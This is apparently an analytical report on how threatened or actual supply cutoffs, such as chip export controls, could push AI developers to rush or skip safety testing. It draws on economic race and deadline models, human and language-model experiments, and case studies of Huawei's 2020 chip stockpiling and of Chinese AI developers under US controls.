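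Austin's result depends on a manager who can accept late work. An AI company can postpone a release date it chose itself, so if everyone knows that a cutoff has made the schedule impossible, staff may find it easier to say that the tests aren't finished. But the company can't delay the loss of its power supply by admitting that it is late.

### Thinking and doing before a deadline

In the models so far, the developer knows how to finish and only has to choose its speed. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, modelled someone who isn't sure that their approach will work. Their main example is an entrepreneur who has to reach a milestone before her funding runs out. She can work on her initial idea ("doing"), which may bring a quick solution but will never succeed if the idea is fundamentally flawed. Or she can look for a better approach ("thinking"), for instance through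 customer research. Thinking reliably produces progress if she keeps at it long enough, but she then needs more time to turn that progress into a solution.

Let p be her current estimate of the chance that the initial idea can work, λ the rate at which a workable idea produces a solution, and B the reward. Let μ be the rate at which thinking produces progress, and V(τ) the value of that progress when time τ remains. At any moment, the immediate expected return is

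pλB from doing, and μV(τ) from thinking.

Each unsuccessful spell of doing lowers p, because failure is evidence of a flaw. V(τ) falls to zero as the deadline approaches, whatever she does, because a new approach is worthless without time to use it. Near the end, thinking has practically no chance of success, but the initial idea still has some. She therefore returns to the idea she had given up, even though its earlier failure has made her more pessimistic about it. Carnehl and Schneider call this stage a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football.

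The entrepreneur also finds every moment of work burdensome, so she would like to finish early. Her best plan is to do throughout, to think and then do, or to do, think and do again. Without a deadline, she might start by doing, but once she switched to thinking she would stay with it. If work were no burden and the two methods were equally rewarding when time was plentiful, she would never do before thinking, because thinking early leaves the most time to use what it produces.

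The length of the deadline determines which plan is best. In the example that Carnehl and Schneider use for their figures, the initial idea has a 75 percent chance of being workable, and a workable idea takes 1.33 units of time on average to produce a solution. Thinking takes one unit on average to produce progress, and turning that into a solution takes another. Working costs a tenth of the reward per unit of time. Their algorithm then gives these plans, which she follows until something succeeds:

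| Time until the deadline | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | Do throughout |
| 3 | Think for 1.80, then do for 1.20 |
| 6 | Do for 0.27, think for 4.68, then do for 1.05 |

With six units of time, the developer can begin with a quick gamble on her first idea, since success would save a lot of work and failure would still leave time to think. With three units, she skips the gamble and starts with careful work. With only one, she skips the careful work too. A moderately tight deadline can therefore make her start careful work sooner, but a very tight one keeps her from doing it at all.

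The early gamble can lower the chance of finding a solution in time. Carnehl and Schneider prove that moving all the doing to the end raises that chance if the new approach has the same payoff and working cost as the old one. They conclude that an investor may want to set a deadline shorter than the time available. As a real example of starting too soon, they cite the founder of Triangulate, who admitted rushing to launch a platform without first checking whether customers needed it.

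The developer goes back to the risky idea only if the end is getting closer. If the risk of a cutoff is constant, the developer doesn't go back, because supply is as likely to last through the next month as it was to last through the previous one. A constant risk does favour doing from the start, since thinking requires supply to last through two stages. With the values above, and leaving out the cost of effort, a developer that had to commit to one method would be more likely to succeed by thinking only if supply lasted more than about 2.1 units of time on average. Carnehl and Schneider note that a cutoff without a fixed date still leads to the final gamble if it becomes more likely as time passes. So a developer that watches trade talks slowly break down may behave like one with a fixed date.

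Some economists have also added deadlines to patent races, though they study effort instead of care. In Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang's *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), an innovation that arrives after the deadline earns nothing. With two firms and the standard form of the race, the most effective deadline raises effort by about 14 percent. With five firms, the gain is less than 1 percent because competition already pushes them to work hard. A deadline too short for anyone to meet discourages effort, much as the developer above stopped hurrying when it couldn't finish.

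### Failure for the developer and harm to others

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, the only risk is that the problem remains unsolved, and the person who takes the risk bears the loss. But an AI model released without enough testing may do everything its developer wanted and still harm other people. "Thinking" corresponds to work that makes the project more likely to succeed, such as small trial runs before a large training run. Testing whether the finished model can help with cyberattacks doesn't help the developer finish. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that a tight deadline would lead developers to run such tests earlier, except where failing one would stop the model's release.

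Gan's model deals with harm to others and treats safety research as knowledge that protects every later AI model. In that scenario, the danger from the final AI model has to fall by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings, to stay under a fixed monthly limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the lab's compute in safety research, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months, whatever order the lab works in. Gan allows the lab 30 months. If a cutoff ended its work after 18 months, the lab would have less than a month left to build the model, and could not both finish and stay under the limit. The numbers rest on one forecasting group's judgments and on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. But if safety research takes anything like this long, a deadline can make it impossible to finish safely.

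Failing to finish may then be the better outcome for everyone else. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed faces three quarters of the danger in the last three months of its 18-month programme, when its models are most capable. If the lab lost its power supply at month 15, before finishing, most of the danger would never arise. Hurrying to finish by then would take it through the most dangerous stage with less time for safety research.

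## Leads, rivals and the fear of falling behind

Most cutoffs would hit some AI developers and spare their competitors, because an export ban covers certain countries and a supplier can drop a single customer. The developers that keep their supply would then face a weaker rival, so the effect on safety depends on how they respond as well as on what the threatened developer does.

### A lead pays for safety

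*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams give up speed to be safe. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a team that is one unit ahead can take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none.

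A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to stay behind if

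s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the follower would try to overtake it by taking less care.

At e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 gives an 80 percent risk. If e is 0.5, the risks fall to zero and 60 percent.

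### Which competitor loses its supply

Armstrong and colleagues did not model cutoffs, but one can treat a cutoff as a loss of capability. In the table, two teams start with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1. It shows the risk of disaster after one of them loses some capability and everyone knows it.

| Capability lost | Risk if the leader loses it | Risk if the follower loses it |
|---|---|---|
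| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 0% |

In this model, a cutoff aimed at the follower makes the race safer, because the leader can take more precautions and still stay ahead. If the cutoff instead hits the leader, the danger grows as its lead shrinks. The danger is greatest when the two teams are level, because neither can take any precautions without falling behind. If the leader loses still more, the other team takes the lead and the risk falls again.

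A shortage that affects every team can also raise the risk. If it halves every team's capability, it halves the lead. A lead of 0.6 becomes 0.3, and the risk rises from 40 to 70 percent.

Supporters of US chip export controls similarly argue that slowing Chinese developers gives American ones less reason to sacrifice safety for speed and leaves fewer companies in the race. Critics reply that an American company may be racing mainly against other American companies, which can still buy chips. They add that the controls do little to slow the most advanced developers if those developers are outside the targeted country.

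The model supports the reply when the target isn't the leader's closest rival. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent. Removing the third team doesn't change that risk. Removing the second widens the lead to only 0.3, which lowers the risk to 70 percent. Export controls that target the closest rival could therefore help, but not by much if another team is almost as close.

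A cutoff may also increase enmity, especially if the target blames the leader's government. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40 percent. If a cutoff widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 1, the risk would be 60 percent. A bigger lead doesn't reduce the risk if enmity grows by a larger proportion than the lead.

The table describes a cutoff that has already happened. A threatened cutoff doesn't change anyone's capability until it takes effect, so until then the leader has as much reason to hurry as before. The model also has no dates, so it can't be used to predict whether the follower would rush to finish while it still has chips.

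### What the teams know about each other

The results also depend on what teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compared the public case above with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. In all three, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

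When nobody knows anything, all n teams choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it bears an extra risk of ε. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so less capable teams take more risks. In both formulas, safety can't exceed 1.

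The next table gives the average risk of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they have no information, because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to cut corners. The order of the other two cases, private and public information, can change, and public information can be safer when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low.

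Secrecy also changes the effect of a cutoff. Cutting off a follower's chips makes the leader safer only if the leader knows the cutoff worked, which is hard to establish if the follower may have a hidden stockpile. If the leader doesn't know, it takes no extra precautions, and the benefit shown in the first table disappears. If the leader secretly loses capability, it becomes less safe even though nobody else has changed course. With two teams and e = 1, a leader whose capability falls from 1.6 to 1.2 lowers its safety from 0.8 to 0.6. If it still wins, the risk of disaster doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

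### How people played when they fell behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower accepts second place once overtaking would be too dangerous, but real competitors may not. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a version of the 2020 race, with the same two speeds and the same choice between safe and unsafe development in each round.

If both played safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

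As in the 2020 model, a player's risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and only players who won or tied for first could suffer a setback.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, added later, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. One caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this difference, but the summary statistics and the regressions both show more unsafe play in the 10 percent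 group.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest finding is that people copied unsafe behaviour. In the fullest model, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played safe and was about level in the race, such a move would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

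The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker, although the paper's title states it as the main result. In the same model, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 57 percent. This estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. Without the player's first-round move in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). In the preregistered type of regression, the effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

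After some moves, the association with position was reversed. If the player had just played unsafe and the rival had played safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17 per step, so players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, also give small positive values. This may be because unsafe moves put players ahead. Players who like taking risks therefore tend to lead, and the regressions cannot fully separate that preference from the effect of leading.

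The rules of the game also gave a losing player a good reason to be unsafe. Only players in first place could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. This incentive applied even to players who had no fear of falling behind and no hope of catching up. A real developer in last place, however, can still cause harm with a badly tested model, and could face lawsuits or lose customers as a result.

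Fernández Domingos and Han did not test deadlines or cutoffs. Testing a cutoff would mean telling one player in each pair that they would have to stop after a certain round, then comparing both players' choices with those of pairs that had no such limit. Their experiment does suggest that a cutoff could spread unsafe behaviour indirectly, because rivals who see the threatened developer cutting corners may do the same, even though their own supply is secure.

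### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race and found no common pattern. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent, but its sequences of moves differed from most people's.

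The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano, for which the best predictor was the gap between the players.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33.1 percent of the time when it was last and 19.7 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which looks like a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 50.2 percent in last place and 63.2 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suggest that the order reversed because playing unsafe put players ahead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

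The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The experiment therefore adds very little to the evidence on how people or companies behave when they are behind.

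### When two firms hold back

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied two firms that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays within what this knowledge covers. If it goes further, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

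Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by β, where α is larger than β. A firm that races at full speed gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if neither does. If one firm races and this doesn't change what its rival does, the first firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α.

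The outcome depends on how these gains compare with what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would harm a firm as much as the changing risk it faces in a race.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

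In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 is in the middle zone. For two firms that are level and at the edge of what safety knowledge covers, permanent restraint is worth 0.40 to each per unit of current profit, while racing is worth 0.345, so both would prefer restraint. But a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races if it expects the other to.

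Restraint is possible in the middle zone because each firm can respond if the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up gains capability, but its rival then speeds up too and takes back some of the profit. A cutoff can end this restraint by leaving one firm unable to respond.

Suppose that the hazard is 0.9 everywhere beyond the safety limit, and that one of two evenly matched firms loses its supply and can't improve its models. The other firm no longer has to worry about a response. Racing now raises its profit growth by the full (1 − g)α, or 1, which is more than the hazard of 0.9. So it races, although the two firms could have kept each other from racing before the cutoff.

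A partial cutoff does less damage. If the weakened firm can reach a top speed of v, its response reduces the other firm's profit growth by β(v − g). In this example, restraint remains possible if v is at least 0.6. The threat of a response would therefore still be strong enough to sustain restraint if a chip ban slowed a rival by a fifth, but not if it halved the rival's speed.

The 2013 model implies the opposite about cutting off a competitor. In that model, a team far in the lead gains nothing more from speed, because it will win the only prize anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better AI keeps bringing in more money even when no rival is close. Their assumption seems closer to the position of a company that sells access to its models, while the 2013 model's seems closer to a contest for one decisive system.

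The model is less helpful on safety work because safety knowledge in it advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Firms in the model can go too fast, but they have no option to skip a test. The result is therefore relevant to whether a cutoff makes developers hurry, but not to whether they save time by cutting safety work.

### Impatience and hidden progress

The threat of a cutoff can also weaken a firm's restraint before it loses any supply. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that care less about future profits are more inclined to race if the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. In that case, the extra profit begins immediately, while the risk of disaster comes mostly later. A firm that might lose its whole business to a cutoff has reason to discount future profits more heavily. If the chance of that loss is constant over time, it adds to the firm's discount rate.

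The effect may have to be large to matter. In the example above, the discount rate is 3 per unit of time, and it would have to rise to about 6.5 for both firms before restraint became impossible, so the cutoff hazard would have to be larger than the original discount rate. A much smaller hazard would be enough if the firms were barely willing to hold back. The model can't give an exact answer for a threat to only one firm, because both firms in it share one discount rate. But restraint has to be worthwhile for both, so one sufficiently impatient firm would probably be enough to end it.

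Hidden progress also makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, firms see each other's advances only when the new AI is deployed. Before then, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. In the middle zone, restraint can therefore last only if the delay between an advance and its deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators report on models before firms deploy them.

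Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous, but the two results are compatible. Teams that choose only once have another reason to cut corners when they learn that a rival is close. When firms can respond to each other, that information also lets them punish a rival for speeding up. Talks about joint restraint are closer to the second situation, so a developer that hides its chips or moves its work to secret sites to survive a cutoff would make restraint harder to sustain.

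### More than two competitors

With more than two labs, it becomes less certain how the others react when one slows down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models N labs that compete for a commercial prize Π, while each also has a business worth B that it keeps if there is no catastrophe. Starting from equal labs, a small slowdown by one of them makes the others slow down too if

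Π/B > N(N − 2)

and makes them speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the other lab always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times each lab's business, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen.

When one lab drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. But in a large field, a lab that had only a small chance can now improve its odds by more than before by being a little faster. If the prize is modest, this second effect is stronger.

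The condition covers only small changes. In Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each lab's business, a tiny slowdown by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged, but a large one makes them slow down. Gan also assumes that the lab chooses to do less research but keeps its compute, which a cutoff would take away. If rivals responded the same way to a forced slowdown, cutting off one of two competitors could lead the other to slow down, while a mild cutoff of one of five could make the other four speed up.

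## Huawei's 120 days before the 2020 chip ban

In May 2020 the US government gave Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, about four months before it would lose most of its supply of advanced chips. This is probably the clearest case of a technology firm facing a cutoff on a known date. Huawei bought chips ahead on a large scale, an option that most of the models above leave out.

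### The rule and its exceptions

Huawei had been on the US Entity List since May 2019, so companies needed a licence to sell it US goods. But it could still design chips with US software and pay foreign factories to make them. The most important of these factories belonged to TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that relies on US equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule to close this gap.

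From 15 May 2020, a US rule (Federal Register, 2020) required factories using US equipment to have a licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed. Chips already in production by that date were exempt until midnight on 14 September. The Commerce Department called this period 120 days, although the dates are 122 days apart. It gave the extra time to protect foreign chip factories from sudden losses, not to help Huawei.

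The 120-day grace period therefore let Huawei keep receiving its own chips, but only those TSMC had already started making when the rule came out. To benefit much from it, Huawei had to have placed its orders before then.

At first, Huawei could still buy foreign chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the rule to these chips on 17 August. Suppliers could deliver those already in production only until the same September date, 28 days later.

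One commenter had asked the bureau to extend the original grace period to six months to allow for a more realistic production cycle. The bureau refused, saying it had worked out the length with many producers and that no other producer had asked for more time.

### Orders before the rule, deliveries after it

Huawei began buying long before May 2020. In September 2020, its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, officially confirmed for the first time that it had stocked up in 2019 to prepare for sanctions (Lee, 2020, *Huawei has sufficient chips for base stations in stock*). TSMC began raising its output of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important part of a 5G base station, in late 2019, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. By early 2020, Huawei's suppliers were expecting the US to tighten its rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product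 Rule”*.

Huawei reportedly placed another large order with TSMC just before the announcement. Park's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* cites Taiwanese media that put the order at $700 million and a Chinese industry expert who said it covered about half a year's supply. TSMC did not confirm this and said it doesn't disclose order details.

TSMC then had until mid-September to deliver. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that TSMC eventually shipped more than two million Tiangang chips, and that at one point the orders were so large that its executives wondered whether they had underestimated global demand. Both companies declined to comment.

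By a rough estimate, two million chips could have lasted Huawei for years. Chinese carriers had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of the state-owned carriers' orders. If it supplied half of the stations at that pace, two million chips would last almost six years at one chip per station, or about two years at three per station.

In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that the company's phones had no chip supply. According to Fortune, he expected production of Huawei's high-end Kirin phone chips to stop on 15 September and said that this generation might be the last. Neither Huawei nor TSMC disclosed how many Kirin chips were ordered or delivered, but Yu's remarks suggest that deliveries fell well short of what Huawei needed.

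The cutoff also forced Huawei to redesign the processor for its Ascend 910 AI chip so that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced technology, could make it. TSMC had made the processor until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

### The cost and what it bought

The buying shows most clearly in Huawei's cash flow. Its operations brought in 91.4 billion yuan in cash in 2019, according to Huawei's *2019 Annual Report*, but only 35.2 billion ($5.4 billion) in 2020, according to the *Summary of Key Figures in the Huawei 2020 Annual Report*, a fall of 61.5 percent, or about $8.6 billion. Net profit still rose by 3.2 percent. Stockpiling would produce this pattern, because buying chips uses cash immediately but reduces profit only when the company uses or sells them.

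*Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) attributes the whole fall to the rush for chips. Other things also affect a company's cash flow, so it is safer to treat the figure as a sign of how large the rush was than as the price of the stockpile. The $700 million order, if real, would account for only about 8 percent of the fall.

Huawei could afford this. It ended 2020 with 357.4 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, only 3.7 percent less than a year earlier and about ten times the cash its operations generated that year.

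The benefit differed a lot between product lines.

| Product line | Reported state of the stock | Approximate supply after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations for Chinese carriers | Enough through at least 2021 (unnamed sources, October 2020) | 15 months or more |
| Smartphones | Likely to run out in the first or second quarter of 2021 (analyst's estimate, March 2021) | 6 to 9 months |

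Huawei's public statements fit this pattern. In September 2020, Guo told reporters that the company had "sufficient" stock for communications equipment and was looking for phone chips, according to Caixin's *Despite U.S. Chokehold, Huawei Has Enough Chips, Chairman Says* (2020). But he had customers to reassure, and Bloomberg noted that it was unclear how long the base-station stock would last.

The phone estimate comes from Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who was judging from outside Huawei. The company had also sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in late 2020, so the remaining chips could last a little longer.

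The stockpile only delayed the damage. Revenue fell 29 percent, from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. The sale of Honor accounts for part of the drop. Operating cash flow recovered by 69.4 percent, perhaps because Huawei was using up chips it had already paid for.

### How notice turns into stock

A simple calculation shows why the early start mattered. Suppose a firm has N months' notice, and its supplier can deliver m times as much as the firm uses. The firm uses one month's worth each month and stores the rest, so when supply ends it has

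N(m − 1)

months of stock. With four months' notice and deliveries at twice the normal rate, it can store four months' supply.

To store 15 months' supply of base-station chips in four months, Huawei would have needed to receive chips 4.75 times as fast as it normally used them. If the build-up took ten months, from late 2019 to September 2020, 2.5 times as fast would have been enough. The informal warning therefore probably helped Huawei more than the official grace period did.

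The same calculation explains why Huawei ran short of phone chips. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, or 20 million a month. At one main processor per phone, 15 months' supply would have been 300 million processors, about 150 times the reported stock of Tiangang chips, and no supplier could have produced that many extra in a few months.

For base stations, the stock pushed back the effective deadline from September 2020 to the end of 2021 or later, much as a stockpile delays a known cutoff in the worked models above. Huawei could use the extra time to find other suppliers and redesign its products.

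Huawei's chip stockpile shrank because the company built the chips into products and sold them. An AI developer should benefit even more from buying chips before a cutoff, since it keeps the ones it uses to train models.

If a government gives long notice of a ban, the target can avoid part of its effect by stockpiling. Shorter notice makes the ban more effective, but it also takes away stockpiling as the target's best alternative to rushing its work.

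### Restrictions that leaked or were expected

Firms can stockpile even without an official grace period. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US planned to stop sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors, to China. The restriction took effect in December. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, argued that this delay gave Huawei ample time to buy the memory legally, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

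The leak gave about as much warning as the 2020 grace period. It was more useful in one respect, because buyers could presumably still place new orders until December, whereas the 2020 exception covered only chips already in production. But CSIS inferred the stockpile from the dates and cited no purchase records.

It is also unclear how many AI chips the memory was for. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for shell companies working for Huawei, in breach of US export controls. CSIS calculated that these were enough for a million Ascend 910C chips. About a quarter reportedly failed during final assembly, which would leave 750,000. Tom's Hardware accepts that Huawei was stockpiling but says CSIS misidentified the processors and that the 910C uses none made by TSMC.

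Chinese companies also reportedly rushed to buy Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, before the US restricted its sale in April 2025. Without firm figures for orders and deliveries, it is hard to estimate how long these purchases delayed the effects of the restriction.

### When buying ahead doesn't work

Huawei had warning, money and a product it could store, and an AI developer may lack any of these.

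A very short notice period helps only if the goods already exist or are nearly finished. From 17 August 2020, a supplier that had not begun making a chip for Huawei needed a licence to deliver it, however quickly the supplier could make it.

A firm pays for chips long before it earns anything from them, so a young AI company that spends its funds on compute as fast as it raises them may be unable to buy a year's supply early, even with plenty of notice. If several companies expect the same ban, they will also compete for the same limited production. By March 2021 chips were in short supply worldwide, and Barrett points out that Huawei would have had to join the back of the queue even if the US had let it order again.

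Rented compute and electricity are the hardest inputs for a developer to stockpile, and losing either stops work at once. Paying a cloud provider in advance does not help if the provider later refuses service, and running a large data centre on generators for months would take different preparation from storing chips.

A stockpile also lasts only as long as its scarcest part. Huawei had plenty of Tiangang chips but ran short of less important components for the same base stations. Likewise, a million AI processors are of little use without the memory they need.

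### Was testing shortened?

The reports on Huawei's rush for chips do not mention shortened testing or quality control. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the reports are mainly business news about supplies and sales. But it is what one would expect if a firm uses its notice period to buy chips, since placing orders takes little time away from the engineers who test products.

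The closest thing to a loss of quality was in the base stations, and it came from worse parts rather than skipped checks. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei replaced some scarce components with less sophisticated Chinese ones, which may have increased the stations' power consumption. Huawei promised to pay carriers part of the extra electricity cost.

Replacing parts should create more work for testers. Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* describes a system for reviewing changes to components and circuit boards, and says suppliers had to pass a security test before Huawei accepted them. It also says the company obtained more than 70 security and privacy certifications that year. In May 2020 ERNW, a German security firm, reviewed the source code of one of Huawei's 5G products and judged its quality favourably.

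This is the company's own account, written while several governments were questioning the security of its equipment. ERNW's review took place in the month the US announced the rule, so the code was probably written before then. The certifications show that some testing continued, but they don't show whether Huawei spent less time on it than in 2019.

Huawei also had less reason to skip tests than an AI developer might. It sold a steady flow of products rather than trying to finish one decisive project before September. Once it had the chips, it could build and test base stations after the cutoff. A developer that needs its rented servers to finish a model can't postpone the work until after it loses access to them.

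The ban did threaten security in a more direct way. In August 2020 the US government ended a temporary licence that had let companies support Huawei's existing networks and phones. Companies and trade associations had warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that without the licence, users might not get security updates. The bureau let it expire except for research into security flaws and their disclosure, an exemption it expected to reduce the problem. A cutoff can therefore make products less safe even if their maker does not hurry, because the maker may lose help it needs to keep them secure.

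## Chinese AI developers under US chip controls, 2022–2026

Since October 2022, Chinese AI developers have worked under US chip controls that tightened, loosened and tightened again, often with little warning. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) publish far less safety testing than the leading American developers. This gap is consistent with the fear of a cutoff making developers careless, but xAI and Mistral, two Western developers that faced no such controls, also score very badly on safety, and some of the missing tests would have needed little compute.

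### When developers could expect to lose supply

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared they could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

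In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai on the Entity List, as it had earlier done with Huawei, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. That April the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, but it later allowed them again.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule that followed in January, officials would decide each application separately, and exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought for use at home (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

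China's government then became the main obstacle. It limited H200 imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Meanwhile, the official in charge of US export controls had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

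On 16 November 2026 the US also restricted the renting of computing power. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or they face export restrictions themselves, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but it didn't say why.

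It was unclear whether even past rentals of computing capacity to Chinese companies had been legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that providing such capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals.

For most of these four years, developers had good reason to expect more restrictions but didn't know when they would come. In the worked models above, a threat without a date gives a developer little reason to cut corners unless the cutoff is likely to come well before the developer can finish. The chip controls also let developers keep the chips they had already installed. Only the 90-day window of late 2026 resembles the notice that Huawei received in 2020.

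### More compute, or less need for it

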